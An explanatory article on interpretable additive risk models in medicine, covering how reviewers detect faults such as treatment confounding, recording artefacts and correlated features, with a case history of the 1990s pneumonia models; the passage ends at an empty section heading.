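# Can expert reviewers find and fix faults in additive models of patient risk?

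## What an additive risk model is and what reviewers look for in it

An additive risk model predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will die, by starting from a baseline and adding one contribution for each feature of the patient, such as age, body temperature or a history of asthma. Such models are called generalized additive models (GAMs), an idea the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. Medical researchers have since trained them to predict outcomes such as death from pneumonia and return to intensive care. Each contribution depends on only one feature, so software can draw it as a graph, with the feature's values along the bottom and the effect on predicted risk up the side. This graph is a risk curve, also called a shape function or a risk function.

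A reviewer, or curator, is someone who knows the field, inspects the trained model and decides what to keep, change or remove. In medicine the reviewer is a physician, sometimes working with the person who built the model. Reviewers can do this because the model's curves are separate. A neural network trained on the same patients combines their features, so a physician who suspects that it misjudges people with asthma has no single part to inspect or remove.

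### The formula and one patient

In the form that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give it, the model is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is the baseline and $f_j$ is the risk curve of feature $x_j$. If every curve is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary logistic regression. The last sum is optional. It holds the pairwise terms, each of which depends on two features jointly and appears as a heat map instead of a curve. A GAM with such terms is a GA2M. Age and cancer call for one in the pneumonia data: risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Two separate curves could not express this, because a fixed addition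 for cancer would lift the whole age curve without changing its shape.

The link function $g$ sets the scale on which the model adds. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. *What the FAQ*, a help page for the widely used software package InterpretML, explains that the model can't add probabilities directly because two features that each added 0.6 would give a probability of 1.2. Log-odds can take any value, and the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a total score $s$ back into a probability. One extra point multiplies every patient's odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting probability. For example, one point raises a probability of 10% to 23% and a probability of 50% to 73%.

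We can illustrate the arithmetic with an invented patient and realistic numbers. For pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues report a baseline near −2.20, a contribution of +0.35 at age 86, and at least +1 for a fever above 41.5°C. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, or −0.22 in log-odds. Suppose the patient's other features contribute nothing.

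| Term | Contribution | Running total | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| History of asthma | −0.22 | −1.07 | 26% |

A reviewer who distrusts the asthma term can delete it, which returns the prediction to about 30% and leaves the other curves unchanged. Changing a trained model by hand in this way is called an edit. In a refit, the developer drops the feature and trains the model again. Features that are correlated with asthma can then absorb part of its effect, which changes their curves too.

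Deleting a term is safe only if it does not push everyone's risk up or down, which centring prevents. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, point out that one can add any constant to one curve and subtract it from the baseline or another curve without changing any prediction. Because this would make the height of each curve arbitrary, the software shifts every curve until its average over the training patients is zero and moves the difference into the baseline. Suppose one patient in five has a yes-or-no feature, with a score of −0.50 for those who have it and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.10, so centring changes the scores to −0.40 and +0.10 and lowers the baseline by 0.10, leaving every total the same. Removing the uncentred term would have raised the average score by 0.10, but removing the centred one does not change it. (Strictly,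 this holds for the average log-odds. The average probability can change slightly because the conversion between the two is not linear.) After centring, a value above zero means more risk than the average patient carries from that feature.

Pairwise terms reintroduce the same ambiguity, since part of the effect of age could sit either in the age curve or in the heat map for age and cancer. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a remedy called purification, which moves any effect of a single feature out of the heat maps and into that feature's own curve. Without this step, a reviewer could delete the age curve and leave some of the effect of age in the heat map.

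### How boosted trees produce the curves

Early additive models used smooth curves. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the explainable boosting machine (EBM) as free software. It builds its curves from many small decision trees. Training begins with no curves. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a small tree that uses only that feature to predict the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve, and moves to the next feature. After the last feature it starts again. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds for the best results. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features does not matter, and two related features, such as two blood tests of kidney function, share an effect that the algorithm might otherwise have assigned entirely to the earlier one.

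Each tree divides the range of its feature into intervals and assigns a value to each, so the sum of the trees is a step function. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes each curve as a lookup table when the model is in use. The software finds the patient's interval, reads off its score and adds it to the others. A step function can show a sudden jump in risk that a smooth curve would blur. The jump is useful to a reviewer if it comes from something real in the hospital, but a handful of unusual patients can also produce one, which is a nuisance. After the single-feature curves are fixed, the algorithm adds terms for the pairs of features that best account for the remaining errors. For pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

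Error bars and a histogram help a reader judge how much of a curve to believe. The software trains the whole model several times on random subsamples of the patients, a procedure called bagging, and draws the average curve with the spread among the versions as error bars. InterpretML now trains 16 versions by default, while Caruana and colleagues trained 100. A wide error bar means slightly different data could have produced a noticeably different curve. The histogram beneath the curve shows how many patients had each value, and the error bars are often wide where it shows no patients.

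Narrow error bars are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure only how much the curve depends on which patients were sampled. Every subsample comes from the same hospitals, so a distortion caused by their habits of treatment or record-keeping will appear in every version of the curve. Lengerich and colleagues describe the lower risk for patients with asthma as robustly estimated, but it would still mislead anyone deciding whom to send home.

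### Misalignment and inaccuracy

A model of patient risk can be misaligned, inaccurate or both. It is misaligned if what it has learned to predict differs from what its users need for their decision. It is inaccurate if its predictions differ from what happens to patients like those in its data.

The pneumonia records describe patients who received the care their doctors chose, so a model trained on them estimates the risk of death under that care. An insurer needs this estimate to forecast deaths among members who will keep receiving the usual care, but a physician deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk of death if the patient goes home. The two risks may be close for most patients, but they are far apart for patients with asthma, who often went directly to intensive care. In the slides of a talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Rich Caruana of Microsoft says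 that the unedited model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

Testing the model on patients held back from training does not expose the problem, because those patients received the same care. Caruana notes that the low score for asthma improves the model's accuracy on this test, so a reviewer who corrects the score may lower the measured accuracy.

Accuracy after deployment can mislead as well. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose their treatment and die sooner than before, because fast-growing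 tumours respond better to radiation. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as it did before deployment, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would count the result as a success. The example is hypothetical, but it requires only ordinary medical assumptions.

Misalignment depends on the model's use, so no one can detect it from a curve alone. The reviewer has to know which decision the prediction will inform and ask whether each curve would push that decision the wrong way.

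### The faults reviewers look for

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on four kinds of problem to look for before they inspected the model: disparities in care that it should not reproduce, artefacts of how the data were generated, contradictions of medical knowledge, and curves whose effect nobody could understand. The last two describe how a curve looks to the reviewer, and they can have several causes. A reviewer needs some idea of the cause, because the right repair depends on it.

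**Confounding by treatment** makes patients at high risk look safe because they received better or earlier care. Asthma is the standard example. The same distortion can put notches in the curve for a continuous measurement. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports jumps at 175, 200 and 225 in the systolic blood pressure curve of a model of intensive-care deaths. Doctors probably begin a stronger treatment at each of these values, so risk climbs up to the threshold and drops a little just beyond it. Jumps at round numbers are therefore suspect, since they may reflect thresholds that people chose rather than changes in the body. The way patients are selected into the dataset can produce similar distortions without any treatment effect. The same model gives patients with AIDS a lower risk than others, apparently because they were not admitted for something more immediately dangerous. That lower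 risk is correct within intensive care but would be badly wrong if applied to patients elsewhere.

**Recording artefacts** come from the way staff enter measurements or analysts fill gaps. In the pneumonia data that Chen and colleagues examined, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero because staff did not record rates that seemed normal. No patient has a value between 38 and 125. The EBM gave the patients at zero a score of −0.04 and assigned about +0.22 to the range with no data, so a normal pulse appears to raise the risk of death. This would do no harm if hospitals kept leaving out normal values, but the prediction would be wrong if a nurse entered a true rate of 70. Chen and colleagues corrected the curve by hand, lowering the score in the empty range to about that of the patients at zero.

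Another case in their paper can't be repaired this way. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and in a set of intensive-care records 60% of patients had no recorded ratio, mostly because they seemed to be breathing well. The missing values had been replaced with the average of the rest, 323.6. The risk curve therefore drops sharply at about 323, where many fairly healthy patients are grouped with a few whose ratio really is 323 and who are in some danger. Redrawing the curve can't give both groups the right score, because they share one point on the axis. The developer has to give missing values a separate code and refit the model.

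**Noise in sparse regions** is the fault that error bars and histograms show most clearly. The pneumonia curve for age drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns from a few cases, because very few patients were older than 95 and the error bars there are wide enough to fit a flat line. They also mention that people who live past 100 may be unusually hardy. The reviewers in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues used error bars and histograms to disregard wobbles where there were few patients, rather than explain each one.

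**Disparities in care** distort a curve in the opposite direction from the asthma effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that if one group of patients has long received worse treatment, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and clinicians who withhold a scarce treatment from patients with poor prospects will then deny it to the same group. This fault is hard to see because poor care and severe illness both raise the curve, and the reviewer may already expect a high risk in a disadvantaged group. The pneumonia curve for age has a small jump at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the error bars widen at that age and the jump may be noise, so a reviewer cannot tell from the graph which explanation is right.

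### Whole models and single predictions

People can use the same curves to review a whole model or to check a single prediction. In a whole-model review, reviewers go through every term once before the model scores any real patient, as Hegselmann's team did with 85 terms. Anything they remove is gone for all later patients. In a check of a single prediction, a clinician looks at one patient's contributions, usually in order of size, to see why the score is high or low. This check remains practical for models that are too large to read through. Caruana and colleagues trained a model with over 4,000 terms to predict hospital readmission, and found that often fewer than 100 terms were relevant to any one patient.

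Checking single predictions has drawbacks as a way of finding faults, though. The asthma term matters only when the patient has asthma, and it comes near the bottom of a list sorted from the largest increase in risk to the largest decrease. A clinician who notices it corrects only one prediction, and the next clinician has to notice it again. Whole-model review also has a weakness, since the reviewer sees curves and no patients. Only the person at the bedside can catch a mistyped temperature or an illness that the dataset has no column for.

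## Theory: what a risk curve can and cannot reveal

In a whole-model review, the reviewer has to infer what happened in the hospital from the shape of a curve. Treatment can flatten a curve, put jumps in it or reverse it, and a physician will recognise some of these shapes. But other causes can produce the same shapes, and some faults produce no unusual shape.

### How treatment reverses a curve

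Consider an invented condition that makes pneumonia more dangerous. Without treatment, 20% of pneumonia patients with the condition would die, compared with 12% of patients without it. Doctors know this and send 90% of the patients with the condition to intensive care, which cuts their risk to 6%. They also give extra care to 30% of the other patients, whose risk falls to 5%. All these numbers are made up. The death rates in the hospital's records would be

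$$\text{with the condition: } 0.90 \times 6\% + 0.10 \times 20\% = 7.4\%$$

$$\text{without the condition: } 0.30 \times 5\% + 0.70 \times 12\% = 9.9\%$$

In log-odds, 7.4% is −2.53 and 9.9% is −2.21. A model trained on these records therefore gives the condition a contribution of about −0.32, as if it protected patients. Someone deciding whom to admit needs to compare the untreated risks, which are −1.39 and −1.99 in log-odds, so the contribution should be about +0.61. More data would not help, because the model would only estimate −0.32 more precisely.

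A reviewer who notices the wrong sign can delete the term, which sets the contribution to 0. This moves it only about a third of the way from −0.32 to +0.61. If one patient in ten has the condition, the edited model predicts a risk of about 9.6% for everyone, less than half the 20% risk that patients with the condition would face without treatment. Redrawing the term at +0.61 would be better, but the reviewer would have to know the untreated risks, which the curve does not show. Even then, the predicted risk for these patients would be only 16.8%, because the model's estimate for everyone else already includes the benefit of care. To reach 20%, the reviewer would also have to raise the baseline.

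The curve reverses when care removes more of the extra risk than the condition adds. In the example, intensive care lowers the death rate by 12.6 percentage points among patients with the condition, and extra care lowers it by 2.1 points among the rest. The difference of 10.5 points exceeds the 8 points that the condition adds. If doctors sent fewer of these patients to intensive care and nothing else changed, the model would learn a different contribution:

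| Patients with the condition who get intensive care | Their recorded death rate | Contribution the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.8% | +0.54 |
| 50% | 13.0% | +0.31 |
| 72% | 9.9% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 7.4% | −0.32 |

The reversal in the last row is the easiest of these errors to catch, because it contradicts what physicians know. At 50%, the contribution has the right sign but only half the right size, and a reviewer would probably accept it. At 72%, the condition seems not to matter.

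Statisticians have described the same problem without reference to curves. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, point out that when doctors offer treatment to patients with a high predicted risk, they implicitly read the prediction as the risk without treatment. That reading is wrong if patients in the training data began treatment between the prediction and the outcome, which statisticians call treatment drop-in. All the intensive care in the example is drop-in. Developers sometimes train only on patients who are not yet receiving treatment, or include treatment at the time of prediction as a feature, but *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* notes that neither approach deals with drop-in. Sperrin and colleagues favour adjusting the predictions using treatment effects from outside sources such as clinical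 trials. This is not yet usual practice. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review from 2026, reports that most available models in its field still estimate prognosis under the care that patients received.

### Thresholds, jumps and humps

The asthma term has only two values, so treatment can change its size or its sign and nothing else. A continuous measurement gives treatment more ways to show itself, because doctors often start treating at a particular value. At a value $x$, the recorded risk is a mixture:

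$$r(x) = [1 - t(x)]\,u(x) + t(x)\,v(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the risk without treatment, $v(x)$ is the risk with treatment and $t(x)$ is the share of patients whom doctors treat. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this mixture by combining four assumptions about the benefit of treatment with two about doctors' behaviour. In the simulations, treatment either flattens the risk, limits it, lowers the measurement itself, or helps every patient by the same amount. Doctors either follow a threshold strictly or use it as loose guidance.

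Another invented example illustrates the first assumption. Suppose that untreated risk rises by four percentage points with each unit of a blood test, while treatment holds risk at 12% whatever the result. The best policy is to treat everyone above 3, where untreated risk exceeds 12%. The hospital's guideline sets the threshold at 5. If doctors follow it strictly, they treat everyone at 5 or above. If they follow it loosely, they treat 25% of patients at 4, 50% at 5, 75% at 6 and all of them at 7.

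| Test result | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 12% | 16% | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Recorded risk, strict adherence | 12% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Recorded risk, loose adherence | 12% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 12% |

With strict adherence, the recorded risk climbs to almost 20% just below the threshold, then drops suddenly to 12%. With loose adherence, the sudden drop becomes a hump, and the recorded risk is as low for patients with a result of 7 as for those with a result of 3. Lengerich and colleagues found both kinds of artefact, jumps and reversals of direction, in their simulations. They interpret the extra deaths just below a threshold as a sign that doctors should treat earlier.

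A risk curve can bend without being wrong, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, with higher risk on both sides. Lengerich and colleagues are more suspicious of a hump, where risk rises and then falls, since few diseases become less dangerous as they get worse.

The simulations show that treatment alone can produce these shapes. They do not show that a jump or a hump must come from treatment, because they included no other possible cause, such as filled-in missing values or a change in the kind of patient. A reviewer also has less information than the simulator. The reviewer sees one recorded risk at each point on the curve, and that risk depends on three unknown quantities, $u$, $v$ and $t$, so many combinations of them fit the same graph.

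A smooth curve does not rule out a treatment effect either. If doctors in the example treated half of the patients at every test result, the recorded risk would rise evenly from 12% to 20%, while the untreated risk would rise from 12% to 28%. The recorded curve would have half the correct slope and no jump or hump to alert reviewers.

### Evidence from intensive-care records

Lengerich and colleagues looked for these shapes in real patients by training explainable boosting machines on three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-II has about 24,500 hospital stays, MIMIC-III about 27,300 and MIMIC-IV about 76,500. For MIMIC-IV they also plotted how often patients at each value received particular treatments.

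On the curve for blood sodium, risk rises on either side of the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L. In all three datasets, risk stops rising at 150, which marks moderate sodium excess, and then falls. Patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. In the MIMIC-IV records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards.

Creatinine is a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys fail. In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest when creatinine is between 3 and 5 mg/dL and drops sharply at higher values. This drop is more pronounced than in MIMIC-III. Continuous dialysis becomes much more common at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that intensive treatment protected the patients with the highest levels and that patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from it too.

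Other distortions have faded. In the oldest dataset, risk rises steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, goes from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but it rises much less in the newest. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out, though one at 80 remains. The researchers attribute these changes to better care.

The treatment records strengthen the explanation because they could have contradicted it. If doctors had treated patients at 140 and 160 mEq/L the same way, treatment could hardly have caused the fall in risk between those levels. But a matching change in treatment does not establish that the treatment saved lives. Patients with extreme values may have different illnesses. Some people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and may be more stable than someone whose kidneys have just failed. Doctors may also reserve dialysis for patients they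 expect to survive. Nor does the change in treatment match the fall in risk perfectly, since the first increase in dialysis, at 3 mg/dL, comes where the risk of death is near its peak.

The sodium pattern persisted across the three datasets, but they all come from one hospital, so they can't show whether it occurs elsewhere. Lengerich and colleagues accept that proving a causal link would take prospective studies, and that some jumps may reflect sparse data.

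An association with treatment is a good reason for a reviewer not to let the falling part of the sodium curve guide decisions about whom to treat. It is unsafe to assume that someone at 160 mEq/L can do without care, whether better treatment or a different mix of patients explains the fall. But the reviewer can't tell from the association where to redraw the curve, because that again depends on the untreated risk.

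### Correlated features

So far each curve has belonged clearly to one feature. This breaks down when two features carry the same information. Suppose a dataset contains every creatinine result twice, in two different units. For any function $h$, the developer could add $h$ to one curve and subtract it from the other:

$$f_1(x) + f_2(x) = [f_1(x) + h(x)] + [f_2(x) - h(x)]$$

Every prediction stays the same. Centring sets each curve's average to zero, but it does not prevent this exchange, because $h$ can also average zero.

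Editing the curve for one copy can make a correct model wrong. If high creatinine should add 0.6 to the log-odds, one model might assign +0.6 to the first copy and 0 to the second, another +0.3 to each, and a third +1.0 and −0.4. All three make identical predictions. In the third, however, a reviewer would see a curve on which kidney failure appears to protect patients, and would have good reason to suspect a treatment effect. Deleting that curve would leave a contribution of +1.0 instead of the correct +0.6.

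This can also happen when features are not exact copies. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain the general case, which statisticians call concurvity, in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. It arises when some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others, $h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$. Adding any multiple of $h_i$ to the curve for $x_i$ and subtracting the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the curve for $x_j$ then has little effect on the model's predictions.

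They illustrate this with artificial data in which the outcome depends directly on three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$. Since $X_5$ is roughly the square of another feature, $X_3$, a model can use $X_3$ instead. The average prediction error was 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 with $X_3$ replacing $X_5$, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. A reviewer of the second model would see a clear curve for $X_3$, even though it has no direct effect on the outcome.

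The Glasgow Coma Scale is a clinical example. It measures consciousness by adding separate scores for eye opening, speech and movement. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a model on MIMIC-III that gave the total and each component its own risk curve. Because the total is the sum of the components, adding 0.1 per point to the total's curve and subtracting 0.1 per point from each component's curve would leave the predictions unchanged. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed the problem while preparing a questionnaire for doctors. They concluded that reviewers have to interpret such curves as a group, which conflicts with the idea that each term can be interpreted on its own.

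The group's combined contribution is much better determined than any single curve, so a reviewer can still judge whether the model links a low coma score to higher risk. Because the EBM fits features in turn, it also tends to divide a shared effect between them, which makes extreme splits such as +1.0 and −0.4 less likely. This division is still a convention of the software, and a reviewer who deletes one of two equal halves will remove half of a real effect. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping either the total or the components, but not both.

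### Features missing from the records

A hospital may treat patients differently because of a factor that the dataset does not record. The resulting fault has no curve of its own, and its effect spreads across the recorded features related to that factor.

The invented condition from the start of this section shows how faint the trace of a missing feature can be. Suppose one patient in ten has the condition, but the records omit it. Suppose also that wheezing, which is recorded, occurs in 60% of patients with the condition and 15% of the others, and has no effect of its own. About 31% of patients who wheeze then have the condition, compared with 5% of those who do not. The recorded death rates are 9.1% for patients who wheeze and 9.8% for the rest, so the model gives wheezing a contribution of about −0.08. The reversal of −0.32 has shrunk to a nearly flat line that few reviewers would question,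 but patients with the condition are in as much danger as before if they go home. Deleting a feature and refitting can have a similar effect, because the feature is then missing from the model.

Missing features also change how important the recorded ones appear. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), Donnelly, Katta and colleagues examined data on loan defaults. The share of a borrower's accounts that carried a balance seemed clearly important when it was the only feature in their models, but its importance was no longer distinguishable from zero once they added other features. An external risk score remained important after the same test.

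Donnelly and colleagues developed a method that puts upper and lower bounds on the importance a feature would have if no features were missing from the data. The user must first state a limit on how much the missing features could matter. The method then collects every model whose error stays within a threshold based on that limit and reports the range of the feature's importance across those models. With a suitable limit, the range is very likely to contain the true value. But the user has to choose this limit from their own knowledge, because no dataset contains evidence about everything it omits. The bounds also concern a feature's overall importance, so a reviewer could not use them to decide which part of a risk curve to redraw.

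### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even with the same features and the same patients, the choice of algorithm affects what a reviewer sees. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 50% is no better than chance. Four of the most accurate methods were almost level on the two datasets most relevant here, but they disagreed about blood pressure:

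| Method | Usual form of its curves | ROC-AUC, pneumonia | ROC-AUC, MIMIC-II | Systolic blood pressure in MIMIC-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Steps | 85.3% | 83.4% | Jumps near 175, 200 and 225 |
| XGBoost with one-feature trees | Steps | 85.0% | 83.5% | Similar jumps |
| Splines | Smooth | 85.2% | 82.8% | No such jumps |
| Fused lasso | Flat stretches with few steps | 85.3% | 83.4% | No such jumps |

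Chang and colleagues also regard these jumps as traces of treatment thresholds, which the smoother and flatter methods missed. This is less certain in light of another of their experiments, in which they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth spline model. The true curve then had no jumps, but the tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. At least some of the blood-pressure pattern may therefore come from the way trees fit curves. The experiment does not rule out real thresholds, but a reviewer who sees a step in an EBM should look for other evidence before attributing it to doctors' treatment decisions.

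The algorithm can also determine whether a fault is visible. Chang and colleagues compared the ordinary EBM with a variant that always picks the most informative feature next and so relies on fewer features. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, the variant's overall prediction error was only about 0.5% higher. The ordinary EBM showed a clear effect of race, while the variant showed almost none, probably because it had learned the same information from correlated features. Someone checking the variant for racial bias could be falsely reassured by its nearly flat graph for race. The variant's error was also 6% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them. A model that uses few features could overlook a rare disease in the same way.

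A reviewer can learn more by comparing many good models than by studying one. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the existence of many good models to noise in the data. If so, there should be many of them in medicine, where similar patients often have different outcomes. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives an example from artificial data with 1,000 correlated features. In a pool of 1,000 near-optimal models, each using at most ten features, feature 599 took the place of feature 600 and received a similar importance score.

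Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a way to approximate this set for additive models with few steps in their curves. They used it to investigate the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function in MIMIC-II whose curve has a deep dip near 330. Of 10,000 models drawn from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, and some of the others had an upward jump. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the direction varies because the interval contains only 0.012% of the dataset, about three patients.

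This explanation is hard to reconcile with that of Chang and colleagues, who attribute a drop at almost the same place to filled-in missing values. Both could be right if the nearly empty interval lies beside the filled-in value, but a reviewer would need a fine-grained histogram to tell which applies to the curve on the screen.

The same method can search for a model that suits the reviewer. In a diabetes dataset, the curve for blood pressure had an odd jump near 60. Zhong and colleagues asked for a curve that only falls, and the program found one within the set in 0.04 seconds. No model in the set matched two other repairs they requested, so the program returned the closest available curves, each with a small step remaining.

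That is useful for removing an accident of fitting, but it could undo a correction for a treatment effect. A reversed curve fits the records better than the corrected one, so the corrected curve may lie outside the set of good models, and the program would then move it back towards the original error. Agreement among good models does not rule out a treatment effect either, since Lengerich and colleagues found the low risk for patients with asthma in every type of model they used.

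Retraining can also change the curves. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured how far curves move when an insurer updates a model with new data. For each feature, they average the squared difference between the old and new curves over all customers' values, then add up these averages. If one curve rises by 0.2 for every customer and another falls by 0.2, the measure is 0.08, although no prediction has changed.

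They found such offsetting changes in records of car-insurance claims. When the curves stayed the same, the predictions were always stable, but predictions often changed little even when the curves changed a lot. In the curves they examined closely, most of the change occurred where data were sparse, and many of the pairwise terms that contributed most were present in only one of the two EBMs. Starting each new EBM from the old one's predictions reduced the change in the curves by at least half in eight of nine comparisons, usually with a loss of accuracy below 1%. Clinical data may behave differently, but a hospital that retrains its model should not assume that an earlier review still applies.

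Better error bars would address only part of this uncertainty. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the training procedure to average trees instead of summing them. This lets them calculate the uncertainty of each curve without retraining the model many times, so recognising sampling noise takes less computation. The resulting error bars still do not include the disagreement between smooth and stepped models.

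Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one, so they can see which curves depend on arbitrary choices. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, so ten versions of it would mean 560 graphs for experts to read. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a person could make sense of so many alternatives, and suggest that a carefully designed interactive display might help.

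## Case report: the pneumonia models and the asthma finding

In the mid-1990s, researchers mainly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Hospital care cost far more than home care, and a model that predicted the risk of death could help doctors decide whom to admit. One of the group's models produced the asthma finding. Researchers returned to the same patient records in 2015, 2022 and 2025, so the case shows what people noticed in one dataset over thirty years.

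### The rule learner

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 features that might predict death. The researchers trained each method on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

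All of these patients were in hospital. To apply the models to decisions about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they acknowledged, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this directly would have meant choosing at random who stayed in hospital, which they considered unethical because some severely ill people would have gone home.

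One of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the method. One program searched the records for if-then rules, such as one that predicts low risk for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. A second program chose a subset of the rules based on how much worse it is to label a dying patient low-risk than to label a survivor high-risk. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. When the program treated the first error as 30 times worse than the second, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those patients died.

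According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was true of the records, but it was a counterexample to the assumption about home treatment, because these patients did well thanks to the intensive care they received in hospital. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as a feature but do not print the rule. The account comes from Rich Caruana, a member of the project, who published it with new co-authors two decades later.

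### Why the project set the neural network aside

The project's most accurate model was a neural network. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset it had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study of different patients. That study covered 2,287 people, some of whom stayed at home, and predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure.

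| Model | ROC-AUC, 800 training patients | ROC-AUC, 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The project gave up less accuracy by rejecting the network than the usual pair of figures suggests. Logistic regression's 0.77 is a weak baseline, since the model did worse with more data, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The readable rules came within 0.012 of the network, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network's advantage was also small among the 14,199 hospital patients. Caruana and colleagues put its lead over logistic regression at about 0.02, and in the 1997 comparison the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

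The researchers knew they could deal with asthma by retraining the network without the asthma patients, dropping the feature, or relabelling those patients as deaths. They were more worried about what else the network had learned. Because it was more accurate than the rules, it could have picked up harmful patterns that the rules did not contain. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The 1997 paper had already called neural networks a black box, difficult to inspect or to correct with medical knowledge. The group used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

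Anyone who already suspects that a neural network mishandles asthma can test it by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the predictions. But the network doesn't provide a list of things to suspect, whereas a set of rules or curves does. That list may still be incomplete. In the slides for the talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asks which other bad patterns the rule learner had missed.

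Some of the same researchers continued to favour the network. In the 2005 study, which Caruana co-wrote, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, while doctors had treated 280 at home. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following such recommendations in emergency departments across the United States could save almost $1.5 billion a year. However, 132 of the 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues list asthma among the network's inputs but do not discuss it as an exception.

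### What the additive model revealed in 2015

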